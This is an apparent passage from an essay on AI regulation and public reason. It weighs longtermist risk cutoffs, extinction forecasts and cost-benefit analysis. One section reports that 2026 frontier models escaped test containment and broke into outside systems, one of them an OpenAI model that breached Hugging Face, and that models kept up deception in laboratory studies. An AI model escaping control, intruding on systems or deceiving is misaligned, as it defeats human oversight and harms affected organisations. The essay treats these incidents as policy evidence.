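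Public reason allows laws that some citizens oppose, as long as the reasons for them are of a kind those citizens could accept. Suppose a legislature wants to ban cremation. One supporter argues that God will raise the dead and that their bodies must be whole. A Hindu who regards cremation as a religious duty cannot be expected to accept that reason. Another supporter argues that smoke from the crematorium is poisoning the neighbours. The Hindu may think the evidence is weak or that a filter would solve the problem, but she can still see why poisonous smoke matters.

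Schmidt and Barrett (2023), in *Longtermist Political Philosophy*, also discuss theories on which a state is legitimate if the people it governs consent to its rule, or if its decisions come from a fair democratic procedure. On the procedural theory, a legislature could legitimately adopt a cutoff of 10^-13 by majority vote. But Schmidt and Barrett find that longtermism seems to conflict more sharply with legitimacy than with justice, equality or freedom, because citizens do not generally consent to longtermist priorities, vote for them or agree with them.

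### Four premises behind the number

Deriving a cutoff of 10^-13 from 10^16 possible lives requires four value judgements as well as the factual assumptions about how long humanity will last.

The first contested value judgment is that creating happy lives is good. People who hold a person-affecting view, such as the philosopher Jan Narveson, think that bringing a new happy person into existence is neither good nor bad. They can agree that extinction would be terrible for the eight billion people it killed but deny that the absence of descendants would make it worse.

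The second is that values add up across people. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon has defended a view on which a large harm to one person matters more than any number of smaller harms to others. One version compares people's claims one at a time and weights each by the probability of the harm. If we know who the 1,000 patients are, each of them faces almost certain death and nobody else faces more than a one-in-a-trillion risk, so the patients have the strongest claims. If anyone alive could turn out to be one of the patients, each person has a one-in-eight-million chance of dying because of the delay, and should want the model restricted only if it poses a greater risk to them than that.

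The third is that future lives count in full. Policymakers commonly discount future income, but according to Schmidt and Barrett, most philosophers think we should not discount people's well-being just because they will live later. The economist Stephen Marglin defended discounting on democratic grounds, since the citizens a government serves care less about the distant future. Bostrom's 10^16 lives amount to ten million new lives a year for a billion years. Discounting them by 1% a year reduces the total to 10^9, and even a rate of 0.01% reduces it to 10^11.

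The fourth is risk neutrality, which means giving a tiny chance of a vast loss its full proportional weight. People who accept bounded utility or small-probability discounting reject it. Tarsney's permissivism is especially awkward for a government that wants to impose risk neutrality, because on that view a person can refuse to be risk-neutral and still be perfectly rational.

The table shows how the cutoff changes if we drop one premise and keep the other three. As before, we assume that a false positive causes 1,000 deaths and that restriction removes the whole risk without endangering the future.

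| Premise we drop | What replaces it | Cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 10^-13 |
| Creating happy lives is good | Only the eight billion people now alive count | 1.25 × 10^-7 |
| Values add up across people | We compare claims one at a time, and anyone could be a patient | 1.25 × 10^-7 |
| Future lives count in full | We discount future lives by 1% a year | 1.1 × 10^-7 |
| Risk neutrality | We limit how much a loss can count, with k at 10^10 | 10^-7 |

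The last two figures depend on illustrative values for the discount rate and k. But in each case, rejecting a single premise makes the cutoff about a million times less strict.

### Testing the objection

We can now state the political objection in five steps:

1. On fundamental questions, the state may use its power only for reasons that all reasonable citizens could accept.
2. Whether to let some people die in order to remove a small risk to everyone is a fundamental question.
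3. Nobody can justify a cutoff as strict as 10^-13 without all four premises.
4. Reasonable citizens reject at least one of those premises, and the burdens of judgement explain how they can do so without being careless or selfish.
5. Therefore, the state may not impose that cutoff.

This objection would apply even if everyone agreed on the probability that a model is dangerous. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that we cannot estimate that probability well enough to justify policy.

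Step 1 is controversial because many decent people think a government should simply do what is right. Rawls's definition would exclude some of them from the "reasonable" citizens whose agreement matters, and a longtermist may be one of those people. But anyone who rejects the step still has to explain to the patients why a disputed theory about the value of possible people should decide whether they live.

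Step 2 can fail for milder rules. Rawls applied public reason to constitutional essentials and questions of basic justice, but not to many ordinary matters, such as national parks and arts funding. A legislature can pay for an opera house even though some taxpayers think opera is worthless. A duty to publish a safety framework, like the one in California's SB 53, seems closer to funding an opera house than to a question of basic justice. If every AI rule were like that, a majority could base its rules on 10^16 future lives or any other number. But this reply works only where citizens have little to lose from the number's use. A cutoff of 10^-13 could stop almost every advanced model, and in our example 1,000 lives would be lost each time it stopped one. It is hard to see how such a cutoff could fall outside basic justice.

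### Is concern about extinction contested too?

People with very different moral outlooks want to avoid extinction. A parent may fear for their children, and a Catholic may think all human life is sacred. Even the libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick thought that preventing "catastrophic moral horrors" might override property rights. Schmidt and Barrett suggest that action against extinction risks may therefore be publicly justified, since those risks also threaten people now alive. They cite Shulman and Thornley's argument that most measures against such risks pass rich countries' cost-benefit tests even if we count only present people.

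This reply justifies concern about extinction, but not setting the threshold by an astronomical number of future people. Cremer and Kemp (2024), in *Democratising Risk*, point out that duties to later generations can explain why many moral theories oppose extinction, but not why they should accept strong longtermism. Many theories of justice between generations require only that future people have a decent minimum. Schmidt and Barrett also ask whom we would have treated unjustly if no future people ever existed.

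Some philosophers think a law is publicly justified if every reasonable citizen has some reason to prefer it to no law, even if their reasons differ. A cutoff of one in eight million could pass this test. A citizen who counts only present people would think it exactly right, and a longtermist would think it far too lax but better than nothing. A cutoff of 10^-13 could fail, because the citizen who counts only present people would rather have no rule than let 1,000 patients die to save 0.008 of a life.

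### Would ignoring future people be neutral?

A longtermist can reply that a cutoff of one in eight million gives future people no weight, which is also a contested judgement. The government has to use some cutoff, and any cutoff gives future people some weight or none, whatever the government says about them.

A defender of public reason can answer that the government has only declined to use a premise that some citizens reject, and has not judged future lives to be worthless. Governments do this all the time. For example, a state that doesn't pay for prayers for the dead takes no position on whether such prayers help. If they do help, though, the dead are no better off than if the state had judged the prayers useless.

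The longtermist is still right that the lower number is not neutral. Almost everyone gives some weight to their grandchildren's generation, and counting ten billion people in the next century would lower the cutoff from one in eight million to one in 18 million. Counting all 10^16 future lives at a millionth of the weight of a present one would have the same result. The longtermist's reply therefore justifies some concern for future people, but there is no public reason to count them at full weight instead of a millionth.

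### Nobody consented to a false negative

Consent can also count in favour of restriction. If the government lets a developer release a dangerous model, it exposes eight billion people to a risk they never accepted, and most of them cannot vote in that country. Anyone who objects to imposing on people without their consent should take these people into account.

This is a strong reply on behalf of people now alive, because everyone can accept "it might kill you" as a reason. It shows that a government can wrong people by permitting a model. But the 1,000 patients didn't consent to dying while they waited for a safe model either, so we still need to compare the two risks. The reply doesn't support the larger number, because people who never come to exist have had nothing imposed on them.

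### Can high stakes override legitimacy?

Longtermists can also defend the larger number with an argument Schmidt and Barrett adapt from Greaves and MacAskill, that high enough stakes outweigh considerations such as justice and legitimacy. Most of us accept this in wars and natural disasters, and the stakes over the long-term future might be far higher.

But the citizens in our example disagree about how high the stakes are. The stakes are enormous only if creating happy lives is good, the value of those lives adds up, and we don't discount it much. A government that used the size of the stakes to justify overriding this disagreement would be relying on premises that some citizens reject.

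The political theorist Ross Mittiga argues that emergencies can make normally illegitimate powers legitimate and that climate change may be a continuing emergency of this kind. Schmidt and Barrett reply that most theorists think a state can lose its legitimacy by behaving badly, but few think it can gain legitimacy by doing enough good. They add that a permanent state of emergency should worry longtermists themselves, since it could lead to lasting tyranny. Cremer and Kemp cite a study of natural disasters that found more deaths where governments had more emergency powers, even after accounting for the disaster's severity. This is only a correlation, but it gives little support to the idea that suspending the usual rules makes people safer.

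### Can institutions for the far future be democratic?

Schmidt and Barrett defend "institutional longtermism", the view that we should often give significant weight to long-term effects when we judge institutions. They accept that present voters may reject longtermist policies, but they question whether a democracy that leaves out future people lives up to its own ideals.

One theory of democracy holds that everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it, and another that everyone subject to the decision should. Both principles are hard to apply to future people, even though they seem at first to include them. Our decisions change who will be born, so it is hard to say that a decision made a particular future person worse off. The political theorist Ludvig Beckman also argues that we can't rule over future people, because they can repeal our laws. Extinction makes both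 principles even harder to apply, since it would leave nobody to be ruled or to repeal anything.

Schmidt and Barrett also argue that democracy is useful to longtermists. Democracies seem less likely to fight each other and may be better at correcting their mistakes. In the one systematic attempt they know of to measure how well governments pursue long-term goals, democracy correlated strongly and positively with performance. In a survey they cite, most legal professionals and laypeople thought the law should protect future people much more than it does. They conclude only that the conflict between longtermism and democracy is less clear than it first appears.

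Gregory and Maheshwari, in a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, answer that this reconciliation fails once we ask what the institutions would need to be like. They think that longtermist institutions need five features:

- **Permanence:** voters cannot abolish them.
- **Irreversibility:** later majorities cannot overturn their decisions.
- **Expert authority:** specialists make the decisions.
- **Insulation:** elections, budgets and protests cannot put pressure on them.
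- **Temporal asymmetry:** future people's interests win when they conflict with ours.

In their "Substitution Test", Gregory and Maheshwari imagine replacing parts of a democracy one at a time. Life appointments replace regular elections, and entrenched rules replace the power to change course. Officials answer to their own idea of what future generations want instead of to living voters, and experts settle questions that citizens used to argue about. Elections might continue, but Gregory and Maheshwari think the system would no longer be a democracy. In one of their examples, changing an AI safety rule requires a 90% majority, so just over 10% of the votes could block a repeal that everyone else wanted.

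A commenter on the post replies that a longtermist might want these features but doesn't need them. Someone who cares about animals might also want laws that 90% of voters could not repeal, but we don't conclude that animal welfare is incompatible with democracy. A law that a simple majority can repeal still does some good while it lasts. The commenter adds that longtermists have a reason to leave decisions to later generations, who will probably know more.

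The commenter is right about capability thresholds. California, New York and Illinois passed theirs as ordinary statutes, and a rule that stops a dangerous model this year has served its purpose even if the next legislature repeals it. Gregory and Maheshwari's argument is much stronger against entrenchment, particularly when combined with temporal asymmetry. If we weighted interests by population, with 10^16 future people, the eight billion people now alive would have less than a millionth of the total weight, so a body that decided on that basis would have almost no reason to listen to its citizens.

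Their own account of democracy also provides a reason to prevent extinction. They value the power of future citizens to change course, and extinction would permanently end that power. We can accept this reason without deciding how many future citizens there will be.

### Whose values shaped the field?

Cremer and Kemp's *Democratising Risk*, first circulated in 2021, is a criticism of existential risk research from inside the field. At the time, Cremer worked at the University of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and Kemp at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. They argue that a "techno-utopian approach" dominates the field. This approach combines strong longtermism, total utilitarianism (the view that we should make total well-being as large as possible) and transhumanism (the view that it would be valuable for humans to develop into something beyond the present species).

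Cremer and Kemp think few people hold this combination of views. In one survey, only 23.6% of philosophers identified with consequentialism, the family of theories that includes utilitarianism. In a 2007 survey of 760 members of a transhumanist association, 90% were men. They add that most of the field's researchers work in Oxford, Cambridge or the San Francisco Bay Area, often with money from billionaires.

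These figures are weaker evidence than they look, because philosophers are not a representative sample of the public and a view can be unpopular among them without being unreasonable. Cremer and Kemp acknowledge that whether a view is representative has no bearing on whether it is true. They also cite surveys in which ordinary people sometimes supported adding happy people to the world, though the answers depended on the context. Their criticism is stronger as a claim about power, because researchers who share an uncommon moral outlook have advised governments and influenced a report by the UN Secretary-General.

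Their criticism of Bostrom's definition matters more for thresholds. Bostrom counts a permanent failure to reach advanced technology as an existential catastrophe. If humanity lived for a billion years in peace and equality but its technology had stopped advancing, it would still have suffered a catastrophe under this definition.

This affects q, the chance that restricting a safe model makes humanity lose its long-term future. When q is large enough for the size of the future to cancel out, the government doesn't need to choose between the four premises and their rivals. But this works only if everyone agrees on what counts as losing the future. Otherwise, people who agree on every forecast could still assign different values to q. Someone who accepts Bostrom's definition might include the chance that restriction leads to permanent stagnation, while someone content with a billion quiet years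 would leave it out.

Cremer and Kemp propose that researchers separate the questions of how likely extinction is and how bad it would be, and state the moral assumptions behind their estimates. They also want the field to recruit people with a wider range of backgrounds and values and to learn from other sciences of risk. Under their proposal, citizens' assemblies would then discuss the field's policy recommendations, and a wider group of ordinary citizens would approve them.

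For a capability threshold, this would mean publishing the probability of danger separately from the number of lives at stake. An assembly that disagreed with the figure of 10^16 lives could then replace it and keep the test results.

Greater public involvement wouldn't necessarily lead to laxer rules. Cremer and Kemp note that citizens' assemblies on climate change have recommended sweeping measures, and that experts often complain that the public is too afraid of nuclear power and genetically modified crops. An assembly might choose a very strict AI threshold without considering the distant future at all. An assembly vote also doesn't meet Rawls's standard by itself, since a majority can still impose a religious or philosophical doctrine on everyone else.

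### Who may act on longtermism?

Public reason allows citizens to argue for longtermism. Rawls left churches, universities and other associations free to argue from any doctrine. He also allowed people to bring their deepest beliefs into political debate if they gave public reasons in due course. A longtermist can write books, found a party and try to convince everyone that 10^16 future lives should count in full. If nearly everybody agreed, the objection would lose much of its force.

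An official has less freedom. Suppose a state employee reads "foreseeable and material risk" in SB 53 and privately decides that a one-in-ten-trillion risk is material because of the number of future lives at stake. Legislators never voted for that reading, and the developer cannot challenge an assumption that the employee doesn't disclose. This decision would be wrong under both the procedural theory of legitimacy and Rawls's.

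A private developer that sets its own threshold is not using state power. If it keeps a model off the market for the sake of people a billion years from now, it is probably no more bound by public reason than a publisher that refuses to print a book. Patients might object that the company had a duty to help them, but their objection would be to its ethics rather than its political legitimacy.

A developer that sets a threshold too high puts outsiders at risk. We can object to that without relying on Rawls, since companies already have a duty not to endanger people without good reason. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) distinguishes the risk that a society will tolerate from the threshold at which someone must act, and argues that AI safety frameworks have not established what level of risk is acceptable to the public. A company can know exactly when its own safeguards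 apply without knowing whether the people exposed to the remaining risk would accept it.

The line between private and public thresholds is also becoming less clear. Under SB 53, the state now enforces thresholds that companies wrote. If the leading companies agreed on common limits, as Altman and Brockman have proposed, a customer or patient who disliked them might have no other provider to turn to. The companies would then have power close to a regulator's and would owe the public a similar justification.

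### What risk would the public accept?

Surveys from 2025 and 2026 show that many Americans are worried about AI and want the government to control it. Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a poll released on September 30, found that 73% were concerned about a potential threat to human survival and 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports an Associated Press-NORC poll from the following month, in which 64% said AI was developing too fast and eight in ten wanted it kept under human control.

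Fewer people seem to want AI development to stop completely. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) surveyed 1,007 likely voters from online opt-in panels on June 10 and 11, asking them to choose between pairs of policies. One option required companies to adopt safety and security measures for their most advanced models, including measures to prevent AI from "creating bioweapons or evading human control". Respondents preferred this to a ban on systems more powerful than today's by 66% to 21%, and to no regulation, with all responsibility on users, by 78% to 8%. Asked who should lead on standards, 62% chose the government and 24% the companies.

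The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, commissioned a survey of 2,000 American adults between September 29 and October 5, 2025, with a margin of error of 2.2 percentage points. Its report, *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI* (2025), concluded that the public preferred strong, independent oversight and that leading companies' stated aims did not match what Americans wanted.

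Public First's online poll for Politico, conducted on September 13–15, 2026, came closer to asking about a trade-off. It asked whether Americans would accept falling behind other countries in AI if that was necessary to make the systems safer. According to *民调：大多数美国人认为人工智能毁灭人类的风险真实存在* (2026), by the Russian state news agency Sputnik, 43% said they would, while 37% would take the risk to keep the lead. On another question, 48% agreed with pausing development of more advanced systems because present ones are advanced enough, and 31% wanted development to continue because of its benefits. Public argument about extinction that week, after two Anthropic employees had put the risk at 10% within a decade, may have affected the answers.

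Worry about extinction doesn't always make AI a political priority. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reported a survey of 3,008 registered voters from May 29 to June 3. Of those surveyed, 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues.

None of these questions measured the highest chance of extinction a person would accept. Someone who is "concerned" about human survival might tolerate a risk of one in a thousand or object to one in a billion. The questions about safety measures and falling behind other countries also left out future generations, so the answers don't show whether people would accept a cutoff based on 10^16 lives. All the polls were American, although the risk would fall on everyone.

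A better survey would describe the 1,000 patients and ask how dangerous a model would have to be before the government should make them wait. But many people would handle the small probabilities no better than Wilkinson's jurors did, so a quick poll might not reveal much. Members of a citizens' assembly would have time to compare the risk with more familiar ones, such as a plane crash or an asteroid impact, and to hear from both patients and people who worry about extinction.

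## May a government act on probabilities that it cannot justify to the public?

A citizens' assembly that rejected the figure of 10^16 lives would still need to know how likely a model is to be dangerous. Suppose everyone agrees to count only people now alive, and officials announce that a model has a one-in-a-million chance of ending humanity. A patient who has to wait for that model will want to know how the officials arrived at that number.

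In their 2024 essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, published in AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a state should not limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. They apply this principle to beliefs about facts as well as values. If they predicted an 80% chance of aliens landing within ten years, you would ask for their evidence, and they think a forecast of extinction deserves the same response. They also think governments owe a better explanation when a policy is burdensome, especially if the burden falls mostly on a few people.

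A forecast that people may die is the right kind of reason for a government to give. But Rawls also wanted officials to rely on common sense and uncontroversial science, and a probability that nobody can explain doesn't meet that standard.

### Where could the number come from?

An insurer estimates your risk of a car accident from the records of similar drivers, who form a reference class. People have proposed several reference classes for extinction by AI, including animal extinctions and the industrial revolution. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that we can't learn from any of them whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

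Even a large reference class can be a poor guide to the probability of extinction if its events are far smaller. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal took a study of over 13,000 terrorist attacks, whose death tolls follow a regular pattern, and extended the pattern to an attack that kills everyone. This gave a probability of three in a billion over 50 years. The blogger advises against taking that figure seriously, because the data cover about three orders of magnitude and the extrapolation covers another seven. If the trend curved down very slightly, the probability could be a thousand times lower.

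A well-tested theory can make up for missing observations. Nobody has recorded an asteroid impact that ended a civilisation, but astronomers know how the frequency of impacts falls with size, and data from nuclear tests help them calculate how much dust would darken the sky. AI forecasters have no comparable theory. Some use comparisons with the brain to estimate how much computing power human-level AI would need, but they can't infer from this whether people could control such an AI.

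That leaves personal judgement, which can depend heavily on how the question is asked. titotal describes a survey in which college graduates gave a median probability of 2% for extinction by AI before 2100. In a follow-up, the researchers gave the odds of some rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked for an answer in the form "1 in X". The median fell to one in 30 million. If these were estimates for a single model, a regulator with a cutoff of one in eight million would restrict it after the first survey and allow it after the second.

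### Could a track record show whom to trust?

We sometimes trust forecasters who can't explain their methods if they have often been right before. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a good track record doesn't justify this trust when the risks are very small. They imagine two forecasters, F and G, predicting events whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. F always gives the true probability. G does too, except that it gives 1% whenever the true probability is lower.

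Two common scoring rules could compare them. The logarithmic score is the logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to what happened. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't.

F and G differ only on the 1% of events whose true probability is below 1%. For those events, F's average advantage is on the order of 0.01 under the logarithmic score and 0.01^2 under the Brier score. Averaged over all events, it is 100 times smaller, on the order of 0.01^2 and 0.01^3. Luck makes individual scores vary much more than this, with a variance of about 0.1, so the average of N scores has a random error of about √(0.1/N). Making that error much smaller than F's advantage takes on the order of 1/0.01^4 (a hundred million) forecasts under the logarithmic score and 1/0.01^6 (a trillion) under the Brier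 score.

The totals are so large partly because F and G forecast different events, few of which are rare. If they instead answered the same questions, all about events with true probabilities spread evenly below 1%, luck would affect both in nearly the same way. Under the logarithmic score, F would gain an average of about 0.0025 on G per question, with a standard deviation of about 0.05, so roughly 1,000 questions would give F a 95% chance of finishing ahead. About as many questions would be enough under the Brier score.

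We can catch someone who exaggerates small risks if we have enough settled questions about similar risks. We have none for extinction by AI. The objection therefore depends more on the lack of a reference class than on the statistics.

Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the logarithmic score encourages high forecasts, since it gives an infinite penalty to anyone who assigns zero probability to an event that then happens. They acknowledge that an unsure forecaster does best by reporting the average of the probabilities they consider possible. Someone torn equally between 1% and one in a million should report about 0.5%, which is the right figure for calculating expected deaths even though it may look inflated.

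### What have forecasters said?

The essay's main evidence of disagreement is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, in which AI experts and superforecasters spent months trying to persuade each other. Their estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2100 were:

| Group | 25th percentile | Median | 75th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
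| Superforecasters | Close to zero | 0.38% | 1% |

Few participants in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament changed their minds. Narayanan and Kapoor think that if we use any of the tournament's forecasts, we should prefer the superforecasters' over the specialists', because specialists tend to forecast less well. But later results give little support to that preference. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the two groups were about equally accurate on 38 questions with answers known by mid-2025. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* leaves open whether people who forecast well over five to eight years hold different views on long-term risks.

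The same institute now regularly surveys experts. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) introduced the survey, with 339 participants. Narayanan co-wrote the paper. This is consistent with the essay, which supports forecasting AI milestones and economic effects because people can check the results.

In May and June 2026, the panel considered a catastrophe in which AI causes the deaths of more than 10% of the world's people within five years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the experts' median estimates for two scenarios. By 2030, AI is only a capable assistant in the slow scenario, but can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks in the rapid one.

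| AI progress by 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

These figures are not directly comparable with the tournament's, because a catastrophe that killed a billion people would count here even if seven billion survived.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Noetel, 2026) reports a late-2025 study in which 272 experts rated 24 risks over three rounds. According to Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026), the experts saw a one-in-five chance that within five years AI would gain dangerous weapons capabilities or cause mass harm that could kill millions. This estimate covers both a capability and a disaster, and a sceptic might accept that AI would gain the capability but doubt that it would cause mass harm.

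Some people at AI companies give much higher figures. The mathematician Klainerman (2026) lists several in *Will AI kill us all---or just make mathematicians obsolete?*. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10%. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, said about 50% without giving a date, and Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, objects that Hubinger's 10% sounds scientific but has no data behind it. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, reported that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano spoke of a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control very soon, but gave no number.

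Estimates also depend on who is asked. In a 2023 survey, AI researchers gave a median estimate of 5% for extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) asked a similar question of people attending a Harvard event about existential risk and got a median of about 50%. These people had chosen to attend, so they were probably more worried than most.

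### Does doubt favour release?

Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments should not restrict AI development, and add that restrictions would probably increase existential risk. A reader of the essay asks how they can know the effect of restrictions if forecasts are so unreliable. Their doubts about the probability of extinction apply equally to their prediction about restrictions.

They partly answer this in a footnote, where they say that people who want to limit freedom must justify their estimates. This is a reasonable default for most laws, but it only determines who has to provide evidence, and a lack of evidence doesn't make a model safe. The burden could instead fall on whoever imposes a risk on others, which would be the developer, as Häggström proposes.

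A regulator who declines to estimate a risk must still decide what to do about it. One who maximises expected lives among people now alive, and who releases a model to save the 1,000 patients, is in effect putting the chance that a delay would prevent extinction below one in eight million. An official who calls the risk "negligible" without giving a number has still judged its size, and has made that judgement harder to challenge.

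Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that a precise number is no easier to understand. They mention that Lina Khan, as chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist because she put the risk at only 15%. They would use that word only for someone whose estimate was about a thousand times lower.

"AI Existential Risk Probabilities Are Too Unreliable to Inform Policy" argues that governments should choose policies that suit a wide range of risk estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. One objection is that the policies should also do good if the risk is high. A duty to report AI incidents could pass both tests. A long halt to AI development would probably fail the first, because it would waste a great deal if the risk were negligible, though it might save everyone if the risk were high.

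Forecasts can still help as one input among several. A regulator could check whether its decision would be the same at 0.38%, the superforecasters' median, as at 12%, the upper end of the experts' range. If so, it doesn't need to settle which figure is right. If not, it should tell the public which figure it relied on and what evidence supports that figure. Either way, the regulator would need a separate estimate of the difference-making probability.

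Some proposals don't need an exact probability. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,171 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to slow automated AI research. They wrote of "a real risk" that AI might advance beyond our ability to control it, but gave no figure. Preparing the means to slow down sacrifices much less than slowing down, so it makes sense over a wider range of probability estimates.

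### Separating evidence from ignorance

In May 2026, Lohn, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), proposed asking experts for more than one number. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026) asks how likely a star is on a six-sided die if you have seen only three sides, one with a star and two blank.

Lohn distinguishes three answers:

- **Belief** is the strength of the evidence for a star. You know of one star on six sides, so belief is 1/6.
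- **Plausibility** is what remains after you subtract the evidence against a star. Two sides are definitely blank, so plausibility is 4/6.
- **Probability** is 1/3 if you assume that the unseen sides resemble the ones you have seen.

The gap between belief and plausibility comes from the three sides of the die you haven't seen. If you looked at them, the gap would disappear and all three numbers would be the same.

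For AI, Lohn divides an expert's confidence into certainty that there will be a catastrophe (C), certainty that there won't (N), and ignorance (I). The three add up to one. Belief is C, plausibility is 1 − N, and the probability is

p = C / (C + N)

Two experts can therefore give the same probability for very different reasons:

| | C | N | I | Belief | Plausibility | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
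| The die | 1/6 | 2/6 | 3/6 | 17% | 67% | 33% |
| Expert with no ignorance | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0 | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Expert who knows almost nothing | 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.996 | 0.1% | 99.7% | 25% |

Suppose two experts both put the chance of a catastrophe at 25%. The first claims to understand the danger fully and thinks the evidence is mostly against a catastrophe. The second has hardly any evidence either way. A government that heard only the number would not know that the second expert's estimate could change completely after a little research.

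People can also disagree less than they seem to. In one study, a group worried about AI gave a 25% chance of existential catastrophe and a group of sceptics gave 0.1%. Lohn shows that both could have the same belief in catastrophe, 0.05%, if the sceptics had far more confidence in the evidence against it. We can't tell whether they did, because nobody asked them. Lohn therefore wants policymakers to keep asking for probabilities, but also to ask separately how strong the evidence is for and against a catastrophe.

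Combining these answers is difficult. Suppose two independent experts are 15% and 20% certain of catastrophe. If the rest of each expert's judgment is ignorance, their combined belief in catastrophe is 1 − 0.85 × 0.80, or 32%. If the rest is instead certainty that there will be no catastrophe, it falls to 3% or 4.2%, depending on which of two standard rules we use. Lohn admits that this is an important shortcoming and that belief and plausibility are also attempts to "quantify the unknowable".

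A regulator must also decide whether to act on belief, plausibility or probability. If nobody has any evidence for or against a mugger's story, its belief is zero, its plausibility is 100%, and the formula for its probability gives 0/0, which is undefined. A regulator who restricted models whenever a danger was plausible would therefore have to act on every such story, but one who acted only on belief would ignore any danger that nobody had studied. I think high plausibility is a good reason to investigate a model, but that restricting it for long should require evidence that raises belief.

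### What do the 2026 break-ins show?

In 2026, frontier models broke into outside systems during tests. Axios reported that in July, for example, an OpenAI model escaped containment and breached Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The panel's catastrophe forecasts don't reflect that breach because the survey closed on June 10.

These incidents are strong evidence about what models can do and how they behave. A model has now got out of a test and into another company's systems, which a sceptic could once have called speculation. Investigators can look at what the model did and which safeguards failed, and they can repeat the test to see whether a newer model does the same. With enough incidents and repeated tests, they could build a reference class for break-ins.

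The incidents are weaker evidence about extinction, which would require a model to evade control for long enough, and do enough damage, that nobody could stop it. Suppose a reviewer thinks there is a 1% chance that models of this kind will eventually cause extinction. The reviewer also thinks a break-in was certain if they will and 50% likely if they won't, because a model could also break in while recklessly pursuing a harmless goal. The break-in then raises the reviewer's estimate from 1% to about 2%. But if the reviewer had thought there was a 20% chance that the model could break into a real company, the break-in would raise that estimate to almost 100%.

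Lohn makes a similar point about laboratory results. In one study, models kept up a deception 85% of the time, and in another they recommended using tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of simulations. These measurements reduce our ignorance somewhat, but we still don't know how people would respond in a real crisis or how far they would follow a model's advice.

### What could a government tell a sceptic?

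A government could justify some claims about a model's danger to someone who thinks talk of extinction is absurd:

| Claim | What the sceptic can check | Could a restriction rest on it? |
|---|---|---|
| This model can break into well-defended systems | Repeated tests, including tests by outsiders | Yes, if such break-ins would do serious harm |
| This model escaped its test environment | Logs and an independent investigation | Yes, at least until the developer fixes the fault |
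| AI will contribute to a disaster that kills at least 50 people | Past accidents and attacks, and forecasts that will prove right or wrong | Yes, for testing and reporting duties |
| AI has a 10% chance of causing extinction | The arguments on each side, but not the number | Not on the number alone |
| This model has a one-in-ten-trillion chance of causing extinction | Almost nothing | No |

Both groups' forecasts support the third claim. In the 2026 survey, the median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050, and the median superforecaster gave 70%. The public's median was only 35%, so officials would still have to explain why they expected such an event. But they could point to attacks and accidents that people already understand. An event with that many deaths would also meet the death threshold in the definition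 that California, New York and Illinois use.

Officials can tell the patient that a model escaped from a test, that many experts fear extinction and others don't, and that nobody can reliably estimate its probability. This could justify a delay long enough to find out why the model escaped. To keep the model off the market after the developer has fixed the fault and outsiders have confirmed the repair, officials will need new evidence about that model.

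## What cutoff follows if only people alive today are counted?

When officials decide whether a road should have a crash barrier, they estimate how many deaths the barrier would prevent and what the public would pay to prevent them. They don't need a forecast of extinction or a theory about possible people. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley propose that governments use the same kind of cost-benefit analysis for nuclear wars, engineered pandemics and AI disasters.

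Shulman and Thornley argue that governments should spend much more on preventing catastrophes than they do now, even if future generations don't matter at all. They think a democratic government can't rely on the longtermist argument for this spending, because many people reject its premise that it would be an overwhelming loss if future generations never existed. A government that accepted the premise would also have to demand extreme sacrifices from people alive today to reduce the risk very slightly.

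### What a statistical life is worth

The value of a statistical life is the money value of preventing one expected death. If each of 10,000 people would pay $1,180 to lower their risk of dying this year by one in 10,000, together they would pay $11.8 million for one fewer death on average, and that total is the value of a statistical life in this group. The US Department of Transportation used $11.8 million as its main figure for 2021, with a range of about $7 million to $16.5 million to allow for uncertainty.

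The $11.8 million figure describes how people trade money against slight changes in their risk of death. Few would sell their life for that amount. Economists can estimate the figure by surveying people, or by looking at what they pay for smoke alarms and how much extra they earn in dangerous jobs. American agencies rely mainly on wage data, while European agencies tend to use surveys.

### Does a $400 billion package pass?

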